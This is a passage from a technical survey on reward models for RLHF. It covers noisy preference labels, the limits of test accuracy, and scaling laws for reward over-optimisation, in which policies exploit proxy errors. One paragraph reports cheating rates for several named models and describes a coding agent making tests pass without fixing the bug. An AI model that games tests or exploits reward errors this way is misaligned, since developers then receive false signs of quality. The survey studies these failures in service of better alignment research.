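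Noisy labels alone generally cannot determine the flip rate. A recorded 60–40 split is consistent with a true 60–40 split and no flips, a true 70–30 split with 25% of labels flipped, or unanimity with 40% flipped. Choosing among these requires an assumption or other data.

### Excluding suspect labels and checking a few

Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, assumes that similar responses deserve similar scores. It uses *optimal transport*, which matches the items of two distributions so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Here one distribution consists of the labelled responses and the other of the responses with the reward model's predictions. The mismatch between two items is small if the texts are similar and the prediction agrees with the label. Ordinary optimal transport has to match everything, but SelectiveRM uses a *partial* version that matches only a fraction κ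 and leaves out the items with the largest mismatch. These tend to be labels that conflict with those of similar responses. The reward model learns only from what remains. Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus Cleanlab's estimate of the noise rate.

They tested this on the three datasets with the fewest flagged labels, after flipping 20% of the training labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF the mean squared error fell from 0.089 with ordinary training to 0.057, while the best rival method reached 0.062. On UltraFeedback it fell less, from 0.120 to 0.107. They also trained policies against the reward models for 20 steps. The share of safe responses to the adversarial prompts in HarmBench rose from 72.7% to 74.5% for one policy and from 95.3% to 96.5% for another.

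Pan and colleagues argue that real noise varies from one response to the next, but these flips occurred at a fixed rate. Every flipped label was also wrong by construction, so the experiment couldn't show how SelectiveRM treats honest disagreement between annotators.

The later method, from *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate the noise. One network predicts two flip rates for each response, the chance that a good response was marked bad and the chance that a bad one was marked good. The network is trained so that correcting the noisy labels with these rates makes them resemble the trusted labels on similar responses. The reward model then trains on a version of the debiased loss that uses each response's own rates.

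In the experiments, 5% of the labels were clean, and the flip rate of the others varied between responses. The measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
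| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The third row shows that when noise varies between responses, correcting it with a single rate removes most of the benefit, even if the loss function is otherwise the same. CleanRM also improved a policy more than SelectiveRM did. HarmBench safety for Qwen3-8B was 66.5% with ordinary training, 72.7% with SelectiveRM and 79.4% with CleanRM. So far CleanRM works only with labels on single responses, and nobody has extended its loss function to the pairwise comparisons that most reward models use.

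### Recording strength and spread

Another approach is to collect more detailed labels. The HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets record preferences on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. Developers have, for example, counted strong preferences three times as much as weak ones, but they chose these weights by hand. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) learn the boundaries between grades from the data.

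Their model assumes that a rater perceives the difference in reward with some random error and reports the grade whose interval contains the perceived difference. Suppose a simpler scale has five grades, with boundaries at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and the true difference is 1. The chance that the perceived difference falls below any boundary ζ is then σ(ζ − 1), so the rater will say "much better" 27% of the time, "slightly better" 35%, "about the same" 20%, "slightly worse" 14% and "much worse" 5%. A "slightly worse" label is therefore only mild evidence against the better response, but converting it to a binary label would give it the same weight as any other.

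This method made 282 errors on RewardBench, a set of pairs with an agreed better answer, compared with 433 for ordinary Bradley–Terry training. In these errors, the wrong response outscored the right one by an average of 0.50, compared with 3.83 under Bradley–Terry. Afsharrad and colleagues present this as an 87% reduction in severity, but much of it may come from the scale of the scores. Their method penalises large boundaries, which keeps all the scores small, while nothing in the Bradley–Terry loss stops the scores from growing over eight passes through the data. Dividing every Bradley–Terry score by eight would shrink the average error about as much without changing which response scored higher in any pair. Scale therefore can't explain the drop in the number of errors. The best version of the method had a higher RewardBench average than other ways of using the grades in three of six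 combinations of model and dataset.

The method tolerated noise well. Moving every label by one grade left the RewardBench average between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for clean labels. Replacing 25% of labels with random grades did no visible harm either, but this reversed only about 11% of the preferences, because only three of the seven grades favour the other response.

If several people have rated each pair, developers can train on the share who preferred each response, known as a *soft label*. A Bradley–Terry model can represent a 60–40 split only as a small difference in reward, 0.41. It would give the same difference to two nearly identical answers and to two very different ones that divide people sharply. The mean r and standard deviation s in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* can separate these cases. The chance of preferring y₁ is

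Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 60–40 split can mean a difference of 0.36 with both standard deviations at 1, or a difference of 1.8 with both at 5.

On the MultiPref dataset, adding the variance alone raised RewardBench accuracy only slightly, from 71.7% for Bradley–Terry to 73.2%. Adding the threshold labels needed to make the mean and variance identifiable raised it to 80.4%. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, supplied those labels, and neither of the other models received them, so some of the gain probably came from the information about answer quality that DeepSeek-V4-Flash added. On a second benchmark, which uses human preferences, plain Bradley–Terry did slightly better, with 59.3% against 58.2%.

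The predicted variance did help with choosing responses. Scoring each response in best-of-n by a low quantile of its distribution penalises a large s, and the responses chosen this way got higher scores from a gold reward model.

### When the minority is not mistaken

Nearly all these corrections assume that each pair has one true label. In the CleanRM work, Pan and colleagues illustrate varying noise with two reasonable replies to the same user, one offering practical help and the other reassurance. They suppose that the true preference is for practical help, so a rater who prefers reassurance has given a noisy label. If the people who write the trusted labels think the same way, CleanRM will learn to correct such raters' labels. Its loss is provably unbiased, but only relative to the trusted labels.

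Filtering can do this without anyone deciding to. If 60% of raters prefer practical help in a certain kind of conversation, the other 40% give labels that conflict with most labels on similar conversations. SelectiveRM is designed to detect this kind of conflict, and if it removed all the minority's labels, the remaining ones would be unanimous. Majority voting has a similar but weaker effect. With three raters per pair, it turns a 60–40 split into 65–35 and raises the fitted difference in reward from 0.41 to 0.61.

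Filtering is most likely to remove the labels of people with unusual needs, like the low-income students in the earlier example who wanted to hear about Pell Grants. In ordinary training on pooled labels, the majority's labels already outweigh theirs, but their labels still make the difference in reward smaller. Filtering removes that effect, so the reward model will be confident about a question that divides people.

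*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that dataset publishers should release every rater's label. HelpSteer2 at first gave only the average of its raters' scores and later added the individual ones. Soft labels, which record the share of raters who chose each response, preserve minority views, but they also preserve mistakes. If raters slip 20% of the time, a pair on which everyone agrees will look like an 80–20 split. Asking the same people again would reveal the difference. Raters in a real minority of 20% would give the same answer the second time, while raters who slip 20% of the time would repeat their answer only 68% of the time.

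## Why accuracy on test comparisons does not show that a reward model is reliable

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *test accuracy*, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the rater's preferred response higher. But they need *reliability under optimisation*, meaning that responses selected for high scores, or produced by a model trained to get high scores, are also better by the true reward. Noisy labels limit accuracy, but a reward model can be unreliable even when the labels are flawless and its accuracy is close to 100%.

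### A reward model with 99.8% accuracy

Suppose the base policy has produced 1,000 different responses to a prompt. The reward model ranks 999 of them correctly, but the last one is terrible and gets the highest score of all. There are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. The terrible response belongs to 999 of them, and the model makes no mistakes on the others, so its accuracy is at least

1 − 999/499,500 = 99.8%.

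Choosing the highest-scoring of all 1,000 responses still returns the terrible one every time. If the system instead chose from a random 16 of them, the terrible one would be included only 1.6% of the time. This reward model is therefore disastrous under heavy optimisation, even though it is nearly harmless under light optimisation.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Suppose the base policy gives each response a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the terrible one scores 2 points more than the others, whose scores are close together. With a KL penalty and λ = 0.25, the optimal policy multiplies the terrible response's probability relative to the others by e⁸, or about 3,000, and returns it 75% of the time.

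A developer who tested 300 random pairs would see no errors 55% of the time. Any error that did appear would lower the measured accuracy by only as much as a mix-up between two nearly equal responses.

*Calibration* is a different property. A reward model is calibrated if its predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. If the 1,000 scores were far apart, the model would be almost 100% confident about every pair and right about 99.8% of them, so its calibration error would be only 0.2 percentage points.

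### What benchmark scores predict

Accuracy gives some indication of how optimisation will turn out. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on copies of a dataset with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model was used in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies. The researchers then compared each proxy's accuracy with how much of the possible gain in gold reward a policy achieved when optimised against that proxy. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but proxies of similar accuracy sometimes led to very different results.

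Calibration error had almost no predictive value, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. One likely reason is that the scale of the scores affects the reward model's confidence but not which response best-of-n selects.

The proxies in this experiment shared an architecture and differed mainly in how many labels were flipped, so they probably made similar kinds of errors at different rates. Accuracy may well predict less when reward models come from different developers and have different weaknesses.

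*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested a more varied group of reward models. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on seven other tasks, in which each model was used to choose the best of 16 responses.

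Benchmark scores were much more weakly linked to results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they were built from a different Llama model than the policy was. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe rather than simply download the model. They reported the best checkpoint from each setup, which would hide any decline later in training.

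*R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models with similar scores on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. A policy trained against one kept improving, while a policy trained against the other collapsed across general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks. The reward rose steadily during both training runs.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. The further a response's score is above the policy's average, the more training raises that response's probability. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both models rank the responses correctly, but the first gives a training signal only a fiftieth as strong.

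*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over responses that the current policy gives to a prompt. It is 0.0001 for the first model in the example and 0.25 for the second. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time grows tenfold. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not always solve the problem, because a reward model may have large gaps only between the scores of responses that the policy almost never gives.

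The main experiment compared six reward models. Five were trained on different mixtures of data, and the sixth was made by squeezing the gold model's scores together without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate but had the lowest variance, and training with it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard dataset. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial sixth model, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is generally harmful. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

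These results concern the speed of training more than its outcome. Over longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner with the proxies and could fall. For best-of-n, a perfectly accurate reward model remains optimal however small the gaps between its rewards. High variance does not guarantee a good outcome either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward did not rise as much. The best reward model also depended on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

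Some reward model errors can even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) gives an example in which the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. If the mediocre response is much more common at first, a policy trained on these true values settles on it and takes a long time to switch to the best response. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, the policy goes straight to the best one.

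Shang and colleagues used this idea to adjust test accuracy. Their version does not count a misordered pair as an error if the worse response still scores below the policy's average, since training will usually make such a response rarer. In tests with 13 reward models and four policies, it usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

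### Agreement across prompts and within them

Developers who use a language model as a judge often check it by correlating its scores with trusted ones over a whole dataset. A high correlation can be very misleading. Suppose two answers to an easy question are worth 0.8 and 0.9, and two answers to a hard question are worth 0.2 and 0.3. A judge that scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 has a correlation of 0.95 with the true values, yet it picks the worse answer both times. Nearly all the agreement comes from scoring answers to the easy question higher than answers to the hard one, which does not help to choose between answers to the same question.

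*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a milder version of this in 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 scored four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Choosing the response it scored highest for each prompt achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

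Ties were part of the problem, because the judge used only about 20 scores and gave both responses the same one in 67% of pairs. When Landesberg asked it which of two responses was better, the share of the possible improvement it achieved rose from 21% to 61% on a set of 7,000 pairs. That set included 500 very easy pairs, which inflated the results, and the gains were less consistent when the judge chose among four responses.

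Pairwise test accuracy avoids the worst of this because both responses answer the same prompt. But it averages over prompts, so a model can score highly on a test with many easy pairs while doing little better than guessing on close ones.

### When optimisation changes the responses

A reward model's accuracy is measured on a particular set of responses, but optimisation changes the responses it scores. This change, from responses like those in the training pairs to responses produced by optimisation, is a form of *distribution shift*.

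The earlier example shows how large the effect can be. The reward model's accuracy was 99.8% on pairs of different responses from the base policy. After training with λ = 0.25, three-quarters of the policy's responses are the terrible one. About 86% of pairs of different responses from the trained policy therefore contain the terrible response, and the reward model gets all of those pairs wrong. Its accuracy has fallen to 14%, although its scores have not changed.

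LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured how a reward model responds to changes in the input that are unrelated to optimisation. They tested an early open reward model on summaries that people had compared, and then on the same texts translated from English into French, Spanish and German.

| Prompt | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
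|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses harmed performance more than unfamiliar prompts did. LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words. When they changed only some of the words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. When they garbled the summaries heavily, its confidence also fell sharply and its calibration became excellent. Low confidence may therefore identify nonsense but miss responses that are only slightly unusual, which optimisation probably produces more often.

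These figures may understate the problem, because optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates, while translation and random edits do not. Razin and colleagues' experiment comes closer to ordinary RLHF. Their reward model trained only on a standard dataset was 76% accurate on that dataset and 59% accurate on the initial policy's own responses. The model trained only on the policy's responses was 63% accurate on the standard dataset and 66% accurate on the policy's responses. A benchmark built from the standard dataset would have ranked the first model far higher, but models with this profile were the ones that tended to cause reward hacking. Even accuracy on the policy's own responses can become outdated, because the policy keeps changing during training. Reward models with the same test accuracy can also disagree about optimised responses, which is one reason to use ensembles.

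### Tests that come closer to optimisation

The easiest improvement is to choose better test comparisons. Wen and colleagues found that the most informative pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO. PPO moves the policy further, so mistakes in judging the best responses matter more. Using five responses per prompt instead of two also helped slightly. Developers can also check the loss on held-out comparisons, which reflects how confident the wrong predictions were.

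A more direct test is to run best-of-n and measure how the results change as n grows. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, collected 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts that had checkable answers. For each reward model, they plotted how often the highest-scoring response was correct as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. On a set of programming problems, the curves for many reward models rose and then fell, which is a sign of over-optimisation. The 81,760 responses can be reused, so testing another reward model requires only scoring them. But choosing from 32 candidates produces a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats from the original model, and a failure that affects one response in 1,000 would turn up for only about 3% of prompts. Kim (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, cautions that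 the degree of over-optimisation is useful for designing benchmarks but should not itself become the goal.

The most faithful test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and ask people to judge the policy. Frick and colleagues did this with nine reward models, mostly strong performers on the original RewardBench. They generated 128,000 responses to 8,000 prompts, used each reward model to choose training pairs from them, and trained a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each set of pairs with DPO. They then collected 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena over six days. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original model, though within the margin of error. Among these reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

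Accuracy on a large, varied set of human preferences was the best of the predictors that need little compute. It worked better when Frick and colleagues looked at each reward model's weaker categories instead of its average, with the correlation reaching 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training. The correlation is quite uncertain because they tested only nine reward models, and they say that cost prevented them from testing more. They also trained each policy on a fixed set of responses from the original model. PPO keeps generating and scoring new responses, which gives the policy many more chances to find the reward model's errors.

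## Over-optimisation and how it has been measured

Optimising a policy against a reward model almost always raises the proxy reward. The true reward usually rises too at first, though by less than the proxy reward. Over-optimisation is the later stage, when the true reward falls as the proxy reward keeps rising.

Suppose a base policy gives good answers 49.5% of the time, useless answers 49.5% of the time and confident fabrications 1% of the time, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The reward model scores the good and useless answers correctly but gives fabrications a 2. The optimal policies under a KL penalty would then have these averages:

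| Policy | Share of fabrications | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Optimal for λ = 1 | 4% | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Optimal for λ = 0.25 | 52% | 1.51 | −0.05 |

Between the base policy and λ = 1, the true reward rises about two-thirds as much as the proxy reward, so the proxy overstates the improvement, but optimising is still worthwhile. The true reward peaks at 0.69, when λ is about 0.67. If developers lower λ further, the proxy reward keeps rising while fabrications replace good answers, so they can't tell from the proxy scores where the true reward peaked.

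Over-optimisation also differs from cheating on written tests, as when a coding agent makes a test pass without fixing the bug. Researchers who study such cheating count how often a finished model exploits a loophole, which doesn't show whether further optimisation would make its work worse. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report the rates that the security company Gray Swan published for 25 scenarios. These include 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

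### The first measured curves

People had often noticed over-optimisation in RLHF before 2022, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it carefully, using the gold reward model and the smaller proxies described earlier. They also trained two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, but left them out because these did little better than chance. In most experiments the policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, which they optimised by best-of-n or by PPO without a KL penalty. They shifted every model's scores so that the base policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one.

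They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and found that two simple formulas fitted well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, α describes how quickly the score rises, and β describes how quickly the gains erode. Both coefficients depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

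For best-of-n, the slope of the gold score curve is α − 2βd. The slope is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score peaks at α²/(4β). The score returns to its starting value at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and therefore four times the KL divergence. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, and the gold score there is 1. Best-of-n would reach this peak with about 150 samples. With 60,000 samples the gold score would fall to 0.66, and with about 24 million it would be back at its starting value.

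For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β·e^(α/β − 1). If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d² = 7.4 nats, with a gold score of 1.36. The peak's position is very sensitive to β. Lowering β to 0.4 moves it to 20 nats, though its height only rises to 1.79.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted their results up to n = 60,000 well, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. The formula for reinforcement learning has a known flaw, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. The alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

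The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are far more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses according to a proxy with 12 million parameters was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

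### What moves the peak

Larger reward models did better. In the best-of-n experiments, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the parameter count. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every size, and only β fell as the reward model grew. These trends let Gao and colleagues predict the peak gold score for a reward model of a given size.

More data also helped, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than always predicting 50%, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the data helped much less than collecting more. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave an average loss of 0.686 on held-out pairs, four passes through the same comparisons gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 gave 0.655. Surprisingly, larger models didn't get past the 2,000-comparison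 threshold with less data. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicted other results at OpenAI, so it may be a quirk of their setup.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's errors sooner. The comparison covers only two sizes of GPT-3, so it is weak evidence about other models, particularly current ones.

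Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak gold score and to decline from it. Best-of-n selects among responses sampled from the base policy, and its divergence grows roughly with log n. Each PPO step starts from the policy produced by the previous step, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this divergence can be irrelevant to the reward, as when a policy changes which synonyms it prefers without getting better or worse. The same KL divergence can therefore reflect different amounts of optimisation in different methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold peak.

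"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports experiments in which adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score for a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty's effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. The paper notes that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

The formula also suggests what would happen if developers collected new comparisons and retrained the reward model during optimisation. Suppose they do this in k stages, each covering a distance of d/k, and that α and β stay the same. Each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

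d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining the reward model over k stages is predicted to add β·d·log k to the gold score. In the earlier example, with β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, four stages would raise the score from 1.36 to 3.24. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it cannot hold for every k, because the infinite slope at zero implies unlimited gains as the stages get shorter. It is still plausible that retraining raises the gold score, since each new reward model learns from the responses that the policy now produces.

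### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues had not reduced to a formula. They model the world as a large collection of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability p. A policy that has seen M comparisons, and may diverge from the base policy by at most K nats on average, can gain no more than

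σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof has two parts, one for each quantity inside the minimum.

The part about K uses a standard inequality: the average of any quantity f under the optimised policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the base policy. Take f to be t times (reward − μ), for some positive number t. Under the base policy the rewards are normal, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

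gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The part about M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are candidates for a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy can only expect an average reward from those. At best, it finds the best of the 2pM candidates, and the highest of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The 1 in the formula comes from the exact argument, which allows for the number of candidates being random.

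Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get close to this limit. Their method chooses about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which takes at most M comparisons and reveals their full order. The policy then draws as many candidates from these responses at random as its KL budget allows, and returns the best. Because the method ranks only about √(2M) responses, log M in the bound is roughly halved, which reduces the gain by a factor of at most about √2 when M and K are large. The law has the same form with noisy Bradley–Terry labels, though it may take more data to appear.

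The model explains why gains stop, but not why the true reward then falls. Its proxy is the average true reward of each response given the data, so even high scores are correct on average, and extra optimisation may not help but does no harm on average. Real reward models make errors that ideal inference from the same data would avoid.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model labelled 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the chatbot-comparison site LMArena. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, making the larger training sets by adding prompts rather than more pairs for each prompt. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n with every proxy, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached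 at any n.

For the smallest proxy, a straight-line fit to √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A statistical test could not distinguish between the √log M and log M fits. When the labels were noisy, with about a third of them differing from the gold model's ranking, log M fitted slightly better (95.4% against 95.1%). For the two larger proxies, √log M fitted better than log M when the labels were noiseless. Results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with an exponential reweighting of the 8,192 responses, which imitates the optimal policy under a KL penalty. They did not train any policies.

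Whichever of the two formulas is right, the value of extra data falls quickly. Under the √log M law, going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 adds 72% as much to the peak as going from 600 to 1,200, but takes 500 times as many extra comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, doubling it would require raising M to the fourth power, which would take a developer from 600 comparisons to about 130 billion.

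The law also implies that the amount of optimisation, K, should rise in step with log M as the dataset grows. Doubling the data therefore justifies at most another 0.69 nats, which a best-of-n system uses up by doubling n. The bound that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee grows with the logarithm of √M, so a cautious developer would allow half that increase. The formula can't give the budget itself, because nobody knows p. A developer also couldn't copy the experiment's method of stopping at the peak, because finding the peak required the gold scores.

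These results probably understate the value of well-chosen comparisons. The theory assumes that developers pick pairs without knowledge of the rewards, and the experiment drew all its pairs from the base policy. Retraining on an optimised policy's responses would violate the theory's assumption.

### The exact gain from a KL budget

The square root of K appears both in the theory and, for small d, in the best-of-n curve, where R is roughly αd. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula that doesn't assume normally distributed rewards. When the policy is the optimal one for a reward r and a KL coefficient λ, the gain in average reward is

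λ · [KL(π_λ ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π_λ)].

The sum in brackets is the *Jeffreys divergence*, which adds the KL divergences in both directions.

The formula follows from the optimal policy given earlier. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r = λ log(π_λ/π₀) + λ log Z.

The average of this over the optimised policy's responses is λ·KL(π_λ ‖ π₀) + λ log Z. Over the base policy's responses, it is −λ·KL(π₀ ‖ π_λ) + λ log Z. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels the λ log Z terms and gives the formula.

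In the example about South Africa's president, the two answers scored 1.2 and 0.2, and the base policy gave them equally often. With λ = 1, the optimal policy returns the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, so the average reward rises by 0.23. The two divergences are 0.11 and 0.12, which add up to 0.23.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that their result disproves the square-root scaling, but this is too strong. Suppose the base policy's rewards are normal with standard deviation σ. Multiplying a normal density by exp(r/λ) gives another normal density with the same standard deviation, and a mean that is higher by σ²/λ. The KL divergence between two such distributions is the square of the shift divided by 2σ², or σ²/(2λ²), in either direction. The Jeffreys divergence is therefore σ²/λ², and the gain is λ times this, σ²/λ. Since σ/λ = √(2KL), the gain is

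σ√(2KL),

which is exactly the limit from the first part of Aouad and colleagues' proof.

The square-root law fails for other distributions. With λ = 0.25 in the South Africa example, σ√(2KL) is 0.55, but the actual gain is 0.48. The gain is smaller because there are only two answers, and a policy that already returns the better one 98% of the time can improve only slightly.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also rewrite the gain as a covariance under the base policy, which lets them estimate the best achievable trade-off between reward and KL divergence before any training. A thousand responses per prompt were usually enough, although small values of λ needed more. They compared this limit with actual methods on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and responding safely to harmful prompts. Best-of-n was close to the limit at every n, but PPO and GRPO were well below it, even after an extensive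 search for good settings. If rewards are normally distributed, for example, the best of 16 draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the limit for the same KL divergence is 1.92. PPO's larger shortfall fits Gao and colleagues' finding that it uses far more divergence than best-of-n. But Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured reward by the reward model's own score, so a method closer to their limit raises the proxy more efficiently and could over-optimise at a smaller divergence.

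The same approach gives the true reward lost by optimising a faulty proxy. Let the error be the proxy reward minus the true reward. The optimal policy for the proxy is the optimal policy for the true reward, with each response's probability multiplied by exp(error/λ) and rescaled. This lowers the expected true reward when the large multipliers fall on bad responses. An error that is the same for every response doesn't change the policy, so it doesn't reduce the true reward.

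In the example with fabrications, the reward model's error is 3 for fabrications and 0 for everything else. A policy optimised for the true reward would get an average true reward of 0.73 at λ = 1 and 0.98 at λ = 0.25. The policy optimised for the proxy averages 0.66 at λ = 1 and −0.05 at λ = 0.25. The loss in true reward due to the error therefore rises from 0.06 to 1.03, although the reward model is the same.

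### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO uses the same rearranged formula to train a policy directly on preference data. If r = λ log(π/π₀) + λ log Z, then the difference in reward between two responses to a prompt depends only on the policy's probabilities and the base policy's, because the Z terms cancel. Developers can put this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy as if it were a reward model. There is no separate proxy for the policy to exploit, and the policy doesn't generate responses during training, so one might expect over-optimisation to disappear.

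Training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't prevent over-optimisation, according to Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC. If m is the difference in implied reward between the preferred and the rejected response, DPO's loss is −log σ(m), which keeps falling as m grows. IPO's loss is (m − 1)², which rises as m moves away from 1 in either direction, and SLiC's loss is zero once m reaches 1. They ran each method with seven values of λ, the weight on the KL penalty. Since there was no gold reward model, GPT-4 judged how often the policy's summary beat the one in the dataset.

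For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak constraint, performance often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, so developers who routinely finish the pass would miss the peak.

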